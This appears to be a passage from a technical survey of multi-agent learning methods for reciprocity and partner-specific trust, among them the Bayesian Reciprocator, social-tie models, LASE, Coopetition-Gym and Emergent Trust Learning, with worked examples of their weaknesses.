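*Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2010) estimates a partner's attitude, meaning how much it cares about the agent's payoff. Both agents move at once, so the partner's move depends on its attitude, its belief about the agent's attitude, and how it chooses among several equilibria. The agent can't observe any of these, and no formula gives the exact probabilities of all the combinations. Damer and Gini approximate them with a particle filter, a large sample of guesses that the agent reweights as evidence comes in.

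1. The agent draws 400 guesses, called particles. Each is a combination of an attitude, a belief and a way of choosing equilibria. The attitudes and beliefs come from a bell curve centred on 0, and every particle starts with the same weight.
2. After each game, the agent works out for every particle how likely the partner's actual move would have been if that guess were right. It multiplies the particle's weight by this probability.
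3. After a while a few particles hold most of the weight. The agent tracks this with an effective number of particles, 1/Σw², where w is a particle's share of the total weight. If 100 particles shared all the weight equally, the number would be 100.
4. When the effective number drops below 200, the agent draws 400 new particles, favouring those with high weights, and shifts each attitude and belief slightly at random. Without the shifts, it would end up with many copies of the same few guesses.
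5. The agent sets its own attitude to the estimated attitude of its partner plus 0.1, but never below 0 or above 1.

The extra 0.1 gets cooperation started. If two such agents began at 0 and always estimated each other exactly, their attitudes would rise to 0.1, then 0.2, and reach 1 after ten steps. With an indifferent partner, the agent's attitude stays at 0.1, which reduces its payoff little or not at all in 16-move games. The floor of 0 rules out revenge, which would lower the agent's own payoff too.

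Against partners that didn't change, an agent that simply best-responded to the filter's predictions came close to the highest possible payoff after 10 to 20 games. Two agents that both reciprocated took about 30 games to reach the payoffs of fully cooperative players. Damer and Gini note that people usually judge one another's intentions from a few interactions. But the methods they compare with their own need thousands of rounds of a single game.

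With only two moves per game, the filter predicted a partner's behaviour very well but estimated the partner's attitude poorly, because many attitudes lead to the same move. Attitudes were also hard to estimate when the agents' payoffs rose and fell together, or when one agent's gain was nearly always the other's loss. With 32 moves per game, the computation took too long to be practical.

Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, then tested the agent with partners that change. Some drifted a little after every game, while others had a fixed chance per game of being replaced, without notice, by a new random partner. Drift did limited damage. Even when attitudes and beliefs moved by about 0.5 per game, the agent earned more than it would have without learning. Replacement was worse, and the agent could learn nothing once the chance of it rose above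 5% per game, because a new partner then arrived at least every 20 games on average.

These partners changed at random. A partner that deliberately won the agent's goodwill and then betrayed the agent would be a harder test, which Damer and Gini left for later work. The step of 0.1 also suits only games with many moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with attitudes of 0.1 both defect, so neither sees any sign of goodwill and their attitudes never rise.

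### The Bayesian Reciprocator

The Bayesian Reciprocator of Kleiman-Weiner et al. combines inference and goodwill in a single utility function:

U = own payoff + Σ (co-player's payoff × belief that this co-player is also a Reciprocator)

The agent holds a separate belief about each co-player, expressed as a probability. When the probability is 1, the agent values the co-player's payoff as highly as its own, and when it is 0, the agent is indifferent to that payoff. The agent's attitude can therefore move from 1 to 0, further than Levine's formula allows, but it never becomes negative, so the agent is never hostile.

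At the start, the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types it knows about. In the main tests these were a selfish type, which maximises its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which gives everyone's payoff the same weight. Whenever a co-player acts, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type ∝ old belief × probability that this type would take the observed action

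Players sometimes take an action they didn't intend. If the error rate is ε and the game has n actions, the probability of observing an action from a given type of player is 1 − ε if that type would choose it and ε/n otherwise.

Kleiman-Weiner et al. illustrate this with a game in which a donor can either keep its money or pay 1 to give the other player 3. A Reciprocator gives if 3 × belief is more than 1, so its belief has to exceed 1/3. The opening belief of 0.5 is enough. Let the error rate be 0.025 and suppose that Alice, whom Bob has never met, is the first donor. If she is a Reciprocator or an altruist, she intends to give, and the probability that she keeps is 0.0125. If she is selfish, it is 0.975. The belief that she is a Reciprocator after she keeps is therefore

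(0.5 × 0.0125) / (0.5 × 0.0125 + 0.25 × 0.0125 + 0.25 × 0.975) ≈ 0.02

Bob stops giving after one refusal. If Alice gives, his belief rises to only about 0.66, because an altruist would have given too.

To score Alice's later moves, Bob has to know what she would do if she were a Reciprocator. That depends on what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Modelling even a few of these levels takes a lot of computation and can make the beliefs unstable. Kleiman-Weiner et al. avoid the regress by treating an event as common knowledge if both players saw it. Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs about him are the ones an outsider would form from those events. The agent then needs only one set of beliefs for each group of players that has seen the same events. If every interaction is public, one set is enough for the whole population, but if different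 players see different events, the number of sets can reach 2^n for n players, or 1,024 for ten players.

The shortcut lets Bob tell retaliation from greed. In the table, two Reciprocators take turns as donor, and Bob mistakenly keeps his money on the first turn. Each row gives the beliefs about the player who just moved.

| Move | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
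| Bob keeps (mistake) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Alice keeps | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Bob gives | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice gives | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Alice keeps because Bob looks selfish. Bob knows he must look selfish to her, so he sees her refusal as what a Reciprocator would do and becomes more confident that she is one. He gives on his next turn, which brings her belief in him back to 0.5, and she gives too. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept retaliating in turn after the mistake.

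### How it fares under selection

Kleiman-Weiner et al. tested the agent in populations of ten players, with a different random game every time. A donor could do nothing or choose from various gifts, each of which raised the recipient's payoff by more than it lowered the donor's. In each generation, one randomly chosen player copied another player's type, favouring players with high payoffs. About once in a thousand times, it switched to a random type instead.

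When each pair played only one or two rounds, selfish players did best. With three or more rounds, the Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine rounds, it outcompeted selfish players as long as the rate of mistaken actions was below 0.3. Players needed more rounds to identify each other when mistakes were more frequent.

The same agent could also cooperate when players never met twice, provided that others watched. When every action was public, observers could quickly tell an altruist from a Reciprocator, because altruists gave to players who had already acted selfishly. Cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions were mistaken. Misperception was much more damaging, and selfish players took over once observers misread 7.5% of actions. This is a weakness of the common-knowledge shortcut, because observers assume that they all saw the same thing and so can disagree about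 a player without knowing it.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator competed against strategies including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift and an extortionist. Cooperation among these strategies broke down once the error rate passed 0.1, while the Reciprocator still outperformed them at two to three times that rate. It was the most common strategy in nearly every setting tested and widened the range of settings in which cooperation evolved. Kleiman-Weiner et al. used a version of the dilemma in which cooperating costs a fixed amount and gives the partner a fixed benefit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, the Reciprocator's initial belief of 0.5 would make it defect on partners it expected to cooperate and cooperate with those it expected to defect.

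### Partners that are not on the list

In every tournament, the Reciprocator's opening beliefs gave some probability to each type it could meet. An agent outside the laboratory will meet types that its designer never thought of. For example, a partner might alternate between giving and keeping. With the three original types, each gift raises Bob's belief from 0.5 to 0.66, and the refusal that follows returns it to 0.5. His belief never falls below the 1/3 he needs to give, so he gives every time. Over two turns each, the partner earns 5 and Bob earns 1, whereas two players who always give would earn 4 each.

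A partner that has given ten times can also refuse ten times in a row and still receive from Bob, because each refusal cancels one gift. Bob stops giving only after the eleventh refusal. Bob assumes that a partner's type is fixed, so old gifts count as much as recent refusals. Kleiman-Weiner et al. write that the Reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", but this is true only if the agent's list of possible types includes the imitators.

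Because the Reciprocator cares only about its own kind, it also fails to cooperate with other partners that are willing to cooperate. If Bob keeps by mistake in the opening round and Alice gives anyway, he concludes with 96% confidence that she is an altruist. His belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 2%, so he stops giving to her, while she goes on giving to him. Kleiman-Weiner et al. fairly call the agent a "parochial cooperator", but it also exploits unconditional altruists.

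Tit-for-tat players fare little better. Suppose Bob also considers tit-for-tat as a possible type, and gives it, the selfish type and the altruist a prior probability of 1/6 each. After a long run of mutual giving, he puts the probability that his partner is a Reciprocator at about 0.6. Then Bob keeps once by mistake. A Reciprocator would overlook this after such a good record, but a tit-for-tat player keeps in return. That response lowers Bob's probability to about 0.04, and he stops giving unless the partner later does something only a Reciprocator would do. Two agents from different developers could stop cooperating in this way even if both were built to reciprocate.

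A designer could avoid this by judging a partner's conduct and ignoring its type. In a game with labelled moves, one can build a Bayesian tit-for-tat that tracks the probability that its partner is a cooperator and cooperates while that probability is at least 1/2. If the probability starts at 1/2 and the rule assumes that cooperators and defectors make mistakes equally often, each cooperation cancels one defection. The rule then only has to count moves, and it cooperates as long as the partner has cooperated at least as often as it has defected.

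With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this player loses only 1 point to a constant defector, like ordinary tit-for-tat. But if two of them cooperate in the first round and one defects by mistake in the second, the other has counted one cooperation and one defection, so it keeps cooperating. If the mistake comes in the first round, both are cooperating again by the third. The player also cooperates with altruists and with ordinary tit-for-tat. Like the Reciprocator, it does badly against partners that alternate between cooperating and defecting, averaging 1.5 points a round to their 4. It also can't be used in games where nobody has labelled the moves as cooperation or defection.

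### How people learn what others value

The Reciprocator sorts its partners into a few types, whereas Damer and Gini's filter places them on a continuous scale. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked which comes closer to what people do. Their Utility Bayesian Model describes an observer who watches someone choose between two divisions of money and forms beliefs about that person's utility. One version of the utility is

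U = V × own^γ + W × other^γ − α × max(other − own, 0)^γ − β × max(own − other, 0)^γ

V and W are the weights on the two payoffs, α and β are envy and guilt as before, and γ sets how strongly larger amounts count. The observer starts with a bell curve over the likely values of these weights and reweights every combination after each choice, much as the particle filter does. People choose the better option only most of the time:

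probability of choosing A = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

A higher τ means noisier choices. Suppose someone takes 4 and leaves the other player 5, when they could have taken 5 and left 1. If V, γ and τ are all 1 and we ignore envy and guilt, a person with W = 0.5 would do this 73% of the time and a person with W = 0 would do it 27% of the time. Seeing this choice therefore multiplies the odds of W = 0.5 over W = 0 by 2.7. In the Reciprocator's giving game, a single move changes the odds by a factor of 78. Stanley and colleagues' observer needs more evidence, and it learns more from choices with a lot at stake than from choices between similar options.

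In simulations, the observer's estimates of W after 24 choices had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values. The researchers then had 83 people predict the choices of four computer players with fixed preferences. Each model's score measured how improbable it made people's predictions, so a lower score is better. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811, while the best of more than 15,000 models that sorted the computer players into a few types scored about 8,470.

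Stanley and colleagues conclude that people see motives as matters of degree. Their model fits much better than the models with types, but the comparison wasn't quite even. For their own model, they fitted the spread of each person's opening beliefs and the noise that person expected in others' choices, while for the models with types they report fitting only the opening probabilities. With 160 predictions from each person, a model that gave every prediction a probability of 50% would score about 9,200, where lower is better. The best model with types scores only slightly better than that, and the versions of the Utility Bayesian Model without learning or without memory score worse, at 10,684 and 12,058. Part of the gap may therefore be due to poor fitting of the competing models.

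A second experiment had 73 people play one another, switching between choosing and predicting. Payoffs ran from 1 to 5, which allowed 625 different games. Most people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, though they weighted their own about nine times as heavily. In Levine's model, by contrast, nearly three-quarters of people put a negative weight on a stranger's payoff. The difference may come from the games. People who refuse a greedy demand in the ultimatum game may be responding to unkindness, as in Rabin's model, but Levine's formula can only represent this as spite. In Stanley and colleagues' games, the other player made no move that could provoke a response.

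People also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. But when predicting others' choices, they initially expected others to mind being behind more, so they misjudged how much a stranger would mind having more than them. A learning agent that copied people's initial beliefs would start with the same error and would need to observe several choices by each partner to correct it.

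## Updating trust and generosity towards each partner

The Bayesian Reciprocator gives old gifts as much weight as recent refusals. An agent can avoid this if its regard for each partner fades unless the partner keeps renewing it. Some models of this kind change the agent's attitude towards a partner directly. Others update an estimate of how cooperative the partner is, called partner-specific trust, which determines how the agent treats that partner.

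### Social ties

The economists Frans van Dijk and Frans van Winden proposed an early model of a moving attitude in 1997. In their model, people who contribute to a shared good develop social ties. A tie is the weight that one person puts on another's utility, and a person's total utility is

own utility × (other's utility)^tie

A person's tie to a partner grows when the partner contributes more than a certain fraction of what the person contributes, and shrinks when the partner contributes less than that. Van Dijk and van Winden did not specify the exact rule for this change.

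Bault, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2017), in *An affective social tie mechanism*, supplied a rule simple enough to fit to data. They use the linear attitude, own payoff + tie × partner's payoff, and update the tie after every round:

next tie = δ₁ × tie + δ₂ × (partner's contribution − reference contribution)

The persistence δ₁ determines how much of the old tie carries over to the next round, and δ₂ determines how strongly the partner's latest contribution changes it. With δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, the tie is a fixed attitude. With δ₁ = 0, the player reacts only to the last round, much like tit-for-tat.

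In the experiment, 56 students played a game for 29 rounds in fixed, anonymous pairs. Each round, both players split 12 markers between a private account and a shared one. If both put 3 markers in the shared account, each earned 131 points, and if both put in 10, each earned 180. If one put in 3 and the other put in 10, the first earned 229 and the second earned 82. A selfish player does best by putting in 3 whatever the partner does, and a player whose tie to the partner has strength *a* does best by putting in 3 + 7*a*.

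The best-fitting values were about 0.51 for δ₁ and 0.079 for δ₂. Bault and colleagues tried five reference contributions, and the selfish choice of 3 fitted best. The tie towards a partner that has long been giving 10 settles at about 1.1. If the partner then drops to 3, the tie roughly halves every round, and only about 7% remains after four rounds. If the partner instead gives nothing, the tie falls to 0.34 after one round and below zero after two.

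The model's predictions of individual contributions were off by 1.9 markers on average. A second experiment with pairs gave nearly the same values, and estimates from one experiment predicted behaviour in another with errors at most 9% larger. In groups of four, ties seemed to fade faster (δ₁ = 0.18), but that estimate was imprecise.

The moving tie also fitted much better than a fixed weight, scoring 7,480 against 8,246 on a measure where lower is better. However, the fixed model gave all 56 people the same weight, so part of its poor fit may reflect differences between people rather than changes within them. Inequity aversion also did poorly, as its best-fitting guilt setting was about 1.6, which would mean that people throw money away to shrink their own lead.

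Average contributions fell only to 5.3 in the last round, when a purely strategic player would give 3, and only about a third of the players seemed to look ahead. This suggests that the ties were not just strategy. In *Social Ties in a Public Good Experiment*, van Dijk, Sonnemans and van Winden measured ties more directly, as the difference between people's attitude to a stranger before 25 rounds of a similar game and their attitude to their partner afterwards. Bault and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a partner's behaviour in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma affected how people later wanted to divide money with that partner, partly through emotions.

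This rule barely corrects mistakes when two agents both use it. Each agent gives 3 + 7 × its tie, so with the fitted values each tie becomes 0.51 times itself plus 0.55 times the partner's tie. If both coefficients were exactly 0.5 and both ties were 1, each agent would give 10. If one agent then gave 3 by mistake, its partner's tie would fall to 0.5. One round later both ties would be 0.75, and they would stay there. Polevoy and colleagues' floating agents have the same weakness.

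If the two numbers add up to more than 1, goodwill grows back after a mistake, but hostility grows as well. If they add up to less than 1, both agents drift back to selfishness. The fitted values add up to 1.06, but each has a standard error of about 0.2, so we probably can't tell from the data which case applies to people. Two agents that start with no tie and make no random moves would both give 3 forever, so some initial goodwill has to come from elsewhere. The model fit slightly better when each person's tie started at their measured SVO.

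### Sharing reward with helpful co-players

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built a learning agent called LASE that gives part of its own reward to co-players that help it. LASE works out these gifts at each step.

1. The agent looks up its own Q-value for the actions that all the players actually took.
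2. For each co-player, it asks what would have happened if that co-player alone had acted differently. It averages the Q-values over all the co-player's possible actions, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. To judge this, one network turns the agent's own view of the map into a guess at what the co-player sees, and another predicts an action from that guess.
3. It subtracts this average from the actual Q-value. The difference is positive if the co-player did better by the agent than expected.
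4. It divides by the gap between the best and worst Q-values that the co-player could have caused, and again by the number of co-players.
5. If the result is negative, the agent sets it to zero. Otherwise the result is the share of its current reward that it gives to that co-player.

Every agent then trains its policy on the reward it kept plus the gifts it received.

Suppose an agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ignoring future rounds. It thinks its partner is 50% likely to cooperate, so it expects 1.5. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3, which is 1.5 more than expected. The partner's choice could have changed the agent's payoff by at most 3, so the agent gives away half its reward. If it had been 90% sure of cooperation, it would have given away only 10%. In this game, the share of its reward that the agent gives away for a cooperative move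 is always 1 minus the predicted probability of cooperation, and it gives away nothing for a defection.

LASE therefore rewards a partner only when it is more helpful than expected. Kong and colleagues compare this to the happiness people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. This is an odd incentive, because a partner that cooperates at random half the time receives an average of 0.75 a round from a LASE agent that always cooperates, while one that cooperates every time receives nothing.

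It also limits how much two LASE agents cooperate with each other. As cooperation becomes more predictable, the gifts shrink and defecting becomes worthwhile again. Kong and colleagues' equations predict a balance at a cooperation rate of 67% with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 83% with the milder payoffs used in their experiment (1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2). The trained agents cooperated more than this, about 93% of the time, while ordinary selfish learners ended in mutual defection.

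LASE recomputes its gift to each partner at every step, so it keeps little memory of past behaviour. A partner that has cleaned the river for 99 steps and idles on the next gets nothing for that step. A partner's past affects the gift only through LASE's prediction of what the partner will do, and a history of cooperation makes the gifts smaller. Kong and colleagues also tested a version without these predictions, which treated all of a partner's actions as equally likely. It gave away more of its reward (34% instead of 22% in Coins, and 46% instead of 35% in Cleanup), but group rewards changed only slightly, so remembering partners evidently contributed little to LASE's success.

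Because LASE sets negative results to zero, it can withhold gifts from a co-player that harms it but never takes reward away. It can still defend itself through its actions, because it trains on its own reward.

In a four-player version of Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the environment, but it received most of the gifts. Kong and colleagues report an equality score of 0.802 for LASE, compared with 0.496 for agents that each trained on the whole group's reward, although those agents collected more in total. Four agents score 0.75 when one gets nothing and the rest earn the same, and 0.5 when two get nothing and the other two earn the same. The LASE result is fairer, but if the three harvesters earned equal amounts, the cleaner still got only about a sixth of what each of them did.

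The most useful test placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners. Four selfish learners earned almost nothing. When Kong and colleagues put a group-reward agent with three selfish learners, it did all the cleaning and earned nothing while the others harvested. The LASE agent's gifts instead led one selfish learner to clean, and the LASE agent harvested with the other two. The group's total reward was about the same with either agent.

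LASE rewarded cleaning with gifts and so avoided the exploitation that the group-reward agent suffered, but the two selfish harvesters benefited from the cleaning without contributing to the gifts. The method also depends on co-players that are still learning and that count gifts as reward. When Kong and colleagues paired LASE with agents following fixed rules, it gave more to a constant cleaner than to a constant harvester, but its gifts could not have changed either agent's behaviour.

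### Trust that falls faster than it rises

Vik Pant and Eric Yu study "coopetition", in which organisations cooperate to create value and compete over who gets it. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, present twenty environments for training agents in such relationships. In the trust model, an agent stores a number T between 0 and 1 for each partner and compares the partner's action with a baseline:

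signal = tanh(partner's action − baseline)

The tanh function squeezes any difference into the range from −1 to 1. Trust then moves at two different rates:

after a positive signal, next T = T + 0.10 × signal × (1 − T)

after a negative signal, next T = T − 0.30 × |signal| × T

One full-strength defection therefore lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.63. Each full-strength act of cooperation closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so returning to 0.9 takes 13 such acts. If the partner exceeds the baseline by only half a unit, the signal is 0.46 and recovery takes 28 steps.

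These formulas simplify the rule in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025), which also tracks damage to the partner's reputation, R. This damage jumps from 0 to 0.6 after a full defection and then fades by 3% a step. Each gain in trust is multiplied by 1 − R, so a damaged reputation slows recovery. Each loss grows by up to half if the agent depends heavily on the partner. The same defection would then take trust from 0.9 to about 0.5. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) instead uses reputation to set a ceiling on trust, and trust cannot rise while it is above that ceiling. The table compares the three versions for an agent that doesn't depend on its partner, using the 2025 reputation settings throughout.

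| Version | Trust after one defection | Cooperative steps to regain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Coopetition-Gym, May 2026 | 0.63 | 13 |
| Slower gains, October 2025 | 0.63 | 23 |
| Hard ceiling, April 2026 | 0.63 | 71 |

With the hard ceiling, trust doesn't change for the first 16 steps, however well the partner behaves. A designer who adopts the asymmetric trust rule should therefore check which version the code implements.

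The evidence for these rates is thin. Pant and Yu cite psychological research showing that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. In their 2025 simulations, trust typically fell three times as fast as it rose, but largely because of the rates they chose. They also compared the model with the history of the Renault-Nissan alliance and gave it 49 of 60 points on their own scoring scheme. Bault and colleagues' fitted rule has no separate rate for bad behaviour. In their game, a partner could fall at most 3 markers below the reference but rise 9 above it, so one round could strengthen a tie more than weaken it.

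How trust affects behaviour matters as much as how it moves. Pant and Yu add a term to the agent's utility:

0.2 × T × (partner's action − baseline) × own action

The agent gains by doing more when a trusted partner exceeds the baseline and by doing less when the partner falls short. But trust (T) multiplies both responses. As it approaches zero, the agent stops both rewarding and punishing, so it responds more mildly to a distrusted defector than to a trusted one. The rest of the utility function puts a fixed weight on the partner's payoff, based on how much the agent depends on the partner, and losing trust never reduces that weight.

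A partner that only matches the baseline produces a signal of zero, so an offender that returns to ordinary good behaviour regains no trust. For one kind of reciprocal response, Coopetition-Gym uses the partner's own average over the last five steps as the baseline. If a partner that always gave 1 switches permanently to 0, the differences are −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, and then zero, so after five steps constant defection no longer counts as a departure from the baseline.

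### Trust without identities

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, propose Emergent Trust Learning, an addition to an ordinary learning agent that needs only the agent's own reward and what it can observe nearby. The trust value runs from −1 to 1 and changes at each step by

α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-run trust − current trust)

Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was, dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness, and the last term pulls trust back towards its long-run average. The agent mostly sticks to what has worked when trust is high and the situation looks stable, and explores more when trust fluctuates.

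Chen and colleagues' main test is a four-storey tower. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and the agent on each floor may eat 0, 1 or 2 units. All four agents can survive if each eats one unit. After every round the agents move to random floors. Each agent's reward is the food it eats, with a penalty for starving. Agents with Emergent Trust Learning succeeded more than 90% of the time, while two standard learning methods never achieved stable cooperation. When the researchers forced all the agents to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, the success rate took about 3,000 episodes to recover to above 90%.

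These are good results for such a simple addition, but it is hard to tell what produced them. The published formulas don't show how food levels are converted into support and dissatisfaction, and the tower comparison did not include the same agent without trust. Chen and colleagues compared the same agent with and without trust in a grid world with shared resources, where trust reduced conflicts and left more resources on the map over 30 runs.

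This trust is not partner-specific, because the agent doesn't record who caused an outcome. Suppose an agent keeps meeting three co-players in turn, two that always help and one that always harms, and each encounter raises or lowers trust by the same amount. Trust climbs to its maximum, and the agent treats the harmful co-player as well as the helpful ones. If two are harmful and one is helpful, trust falls to its minimum, and the agent treats the helpful co-player as badly as the others. In the tower this may be the best an agent can do, since it never learns who was eating above it. But this kind of trust can't meet the requirement to withdraw cooperation from the offender alone.

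A two-player game has only one possible culprit, so the difference disappears. Chen and colleagues ran a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each 500 rounds long and with a fresh agent each time. Their agent had the highest success rate, ahead of tit-for-tat, where success meant averaging more than 2.5 points a round. No player can average more than 1 against a constant defector, so this measure can't show how well a strategy protects itself against one. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator also counts as a success.

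### An attitude learned for each situation

He, Duhan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, let agents choose their own social value orientation (SVO) from moment to moment, whereas earlier work mostly assigned each agent a fixed one. Their system, SYLPH, steers many robots through a map without collisions. All the robots run the same trained network, so two that meet head-on in a narrow corridor tend to do the same thing, and neither gets out of the way. They can break the deadlock if one becomes more altruistic than the other.

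Each agent picks the partner most likely to get in its way. It computes every agent's shortest path and finds cells where its own path crosses another agent's in a different direction, giving nearer crossings more weight. It keeps the partner with the largest overlap until their paths no longer conflict. One policy chooses an SVO between 0° and 45° towards that partner, and a second chooses moves to maximise the reward given by the SVO projection formula, with the partner's reward replacing the others' average.

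The first policy, which chooses the agent's SVO, needs a different reward. All rewards in this task are zero or negative, so caring about a partner usually means sharing its penalties. If both agents lose 1 at a step, the formula gives −1 at 0° and −1.41 at 45°. An agent that chose its SVO to maximise this result would stay selfish. He and colleagues therefore train the SVO policy on the plain sum of the two agents' rewards. Any agent that could choose its own attitude would face the same problem.

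SYLPH outperformed other learning-based planners on random, room-like and maze-like maps, and the researchers also ran it on real robots. However, its generosity depends on where the partner is going and ignores past behaviour, so a robot that blocked the corridor yesterday gets the same treatment as one that gave way. Agents also see their neighbours' SVOs, which works because they all run the same software and report their SVOs truthfully. An outsider that always reported 0° might get every SYLPH robot to step aside, much as Damer's indifferent agents gained by misreporting their attitudes.

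### Distrust, repair and betrayal

A small example illustrates the dangers of storing a level of trust. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, updates its trust using the Coopetition-Gym formulas with full-strength signals, and cooperates whenever trust is at least 0.5.

If two such agents trust each other at 0.6 and one defects by mistake, the victim's trust falls to 0.42 and it defects in the next round. The first agent's trust, which had risen to 0.64, then drops to 0.45. From then on both defect, and their trust in each other keeps falling. Had they started with trust of 0.72 or more, the victim would have kept cooperating after the mistake. Distrust therefore spirals most easily early in a relationship, before trust has built up.

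To end the spiral, one agent must cooperate without return. Once trust has fallen to zero, the agent must do this seven times to raise its partner's trust to 0.5. It scores 7 points less than it would under mutual defection, and four rounds of restored cooperation would more than make up the loss. But an agent that follows the rule never starts, because its own trust is too low. In games with many moves, the extra 0.1 of goodwill in Damer and Gini's agent serves to start this cooperation.

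A partner can also build trust in order to exploit it. It cooperates until the agent trusts it enough to keep cooperating after one defection, defects once, and then repeats the cycle. The table shows how often the partner can defect this way at different erosion rates, with a building rate of 0.10.

| Erosion rate | Trust needed to survive one defection | Cooperative rounds per defection | Partner's average | Agent's average |
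|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 2 | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 6 | 3.29 | 2.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.91 | 17 | 3.11 | 2.83 |

There is a good case for making trust fall faster than it rises. Compared with equal rates, Pant and Yu's three-to-one ratio reduces how often a partner can defect unpunished from one round in three to one in seven. But faster erosion also makes honest mistakes more dangerous. If the erosion rate is above 0.5, one defection ends even complete trust.

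The results look worse when stakes vary. Because tanh limits the signal, a partner that falls 3 units short of the baseline loses almost as much trust as one that falls 30 units short. A patient exploiter could therefore cooperate when little is at stake and defect when a lot is. Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent avoids this by making its punishment depend on how much the partner gained.

Ties in Bault and colleagues' model are less vulnerable to this kind of exploitation, even though they recover quickly. After a previously generous partner gives nothing for one round, three rounds of giving 10 restore the tie to about 90% of its old strength. Yet a selfish partner that knew the fitted rule would do best, over a long game, by giving about 11 markers every round. A player with a tie gives less as soon as the partner does, so the partner can't defect for several rounds without receiving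 less. Alternating between high and low contributions also earns less than giving the same average amount steadily. The earlier example is easier to exploit because of its threshold, since trust above 0.5 has no effect except to give the partner room to defect.

Neither approach helps in the last round. In the students' game, a partner that drops from 10 markers to 3 then raises its payoff from 180 to 229, and the other player has no later round in which to respond.

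## Training conditions under which reciprocity is learned

Most of the agents described so far reciprocate because a designer wrote a rule for it. Selfish agents can also learn to reciprocate without such a rule, but only if their co-players already return enough cooperation to make it worthwhile, and untrained agents return almost none. Researchers have tried to address this by varying the partners an agent meets in training, or by having the agent account for its partner's learning.

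### Randomised social preferences

An early attempt, *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), gives agents new preferences in every episode. The method first splits the agents into random groups. Each agent then draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for its own payoff and another for the payoff of each other member of its group, and the method scales these weights to add up to 1. Agents put no weight on anyone outside their group. An agent that draws 0.6 for itself and 0.3 for its partner trains on two-thirds of its own payoff plus one-third of its partner's, which is an attitude of 0.5.

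Each agent sees each of these weights with a random error added, and is told how large that error is likely to be. One agent may know almost exactly who cares about whom while its partner has little idea, and an agent can be unsure of its own weights. Baker reasoned that an agent that can't tell friend from foe has to watch how the other agent behaves.

Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. An agent with an attitude of at least 1/2 therefore prefers to cooperate even in a single round. The two players are in the same group in half of all episodes, and three-quarters of the attitudes drawn in those episodes are at least 1/2. So in about three episodes out of eight, an agent's partner has a reason to cooperate even without future rounds.

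After training, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise, and gave the agents accurate information that each was now rewarded only for its own results. Over ten runs, they mostly cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without the random preferences defected against every partner.

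When both agents received identical noisy information, they learned to defect constantly. When the errors in their information differed but were equally large on average, they learned to cooperate, though they often cooperated with constant defectors too. Reciprocity was much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an older version of itself, which kept some variety in the pool. No reciprocity appeared when group members shared rewards almost equally and everyone knew who was in which group.

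Baker also tested whether agents used reputation. In each round, a random pair from a group of three played while the third agent watched. In one test, a trained agent sat out until the last round, then played either a constant cooperator or a constant defector that it had only watched. It usually treated them differently. In a harder test, the agent cooperated with another trained agent for a few rounds, watched that agent play a constant defector, and then played both. It cooperated more with its old partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from reliably. A later paper, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), describes agents that learn to assign reputations and act on them without any extra reward for reputation.

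To study team formation, Baker used a game in which five players each choose another player or sit out. Two players who choose each other get 2 each. If a choice is not returned, the chooser loses 2 and the chosen player gets 1. Selfish learners earned nothing, while agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that usually lasted most of the episode. In a simulated physical world with enough food for only two of three agents, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two kept it away from the food. The two agents cooperated with each other, but this gives little reason to expect that such agents would treat outsiders well.

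The same training raised group rewards in Cleanup and Harvest. Noise made no difference in these games, so randomly making agents value each other's rewards during training was apparently enough to produce the improvement. Baker did not test whether the agents in these games reciprocated.

### Allowing for a partner's learning

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in 2018. Instead of treating its partner as fixed, a LOLA agent simulates the partner's next learning step and looks for the change in its own policy that would earn more against the policy the partner will have afterwards:

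maximise V(own policy, partner's policy + partner's predicted update)

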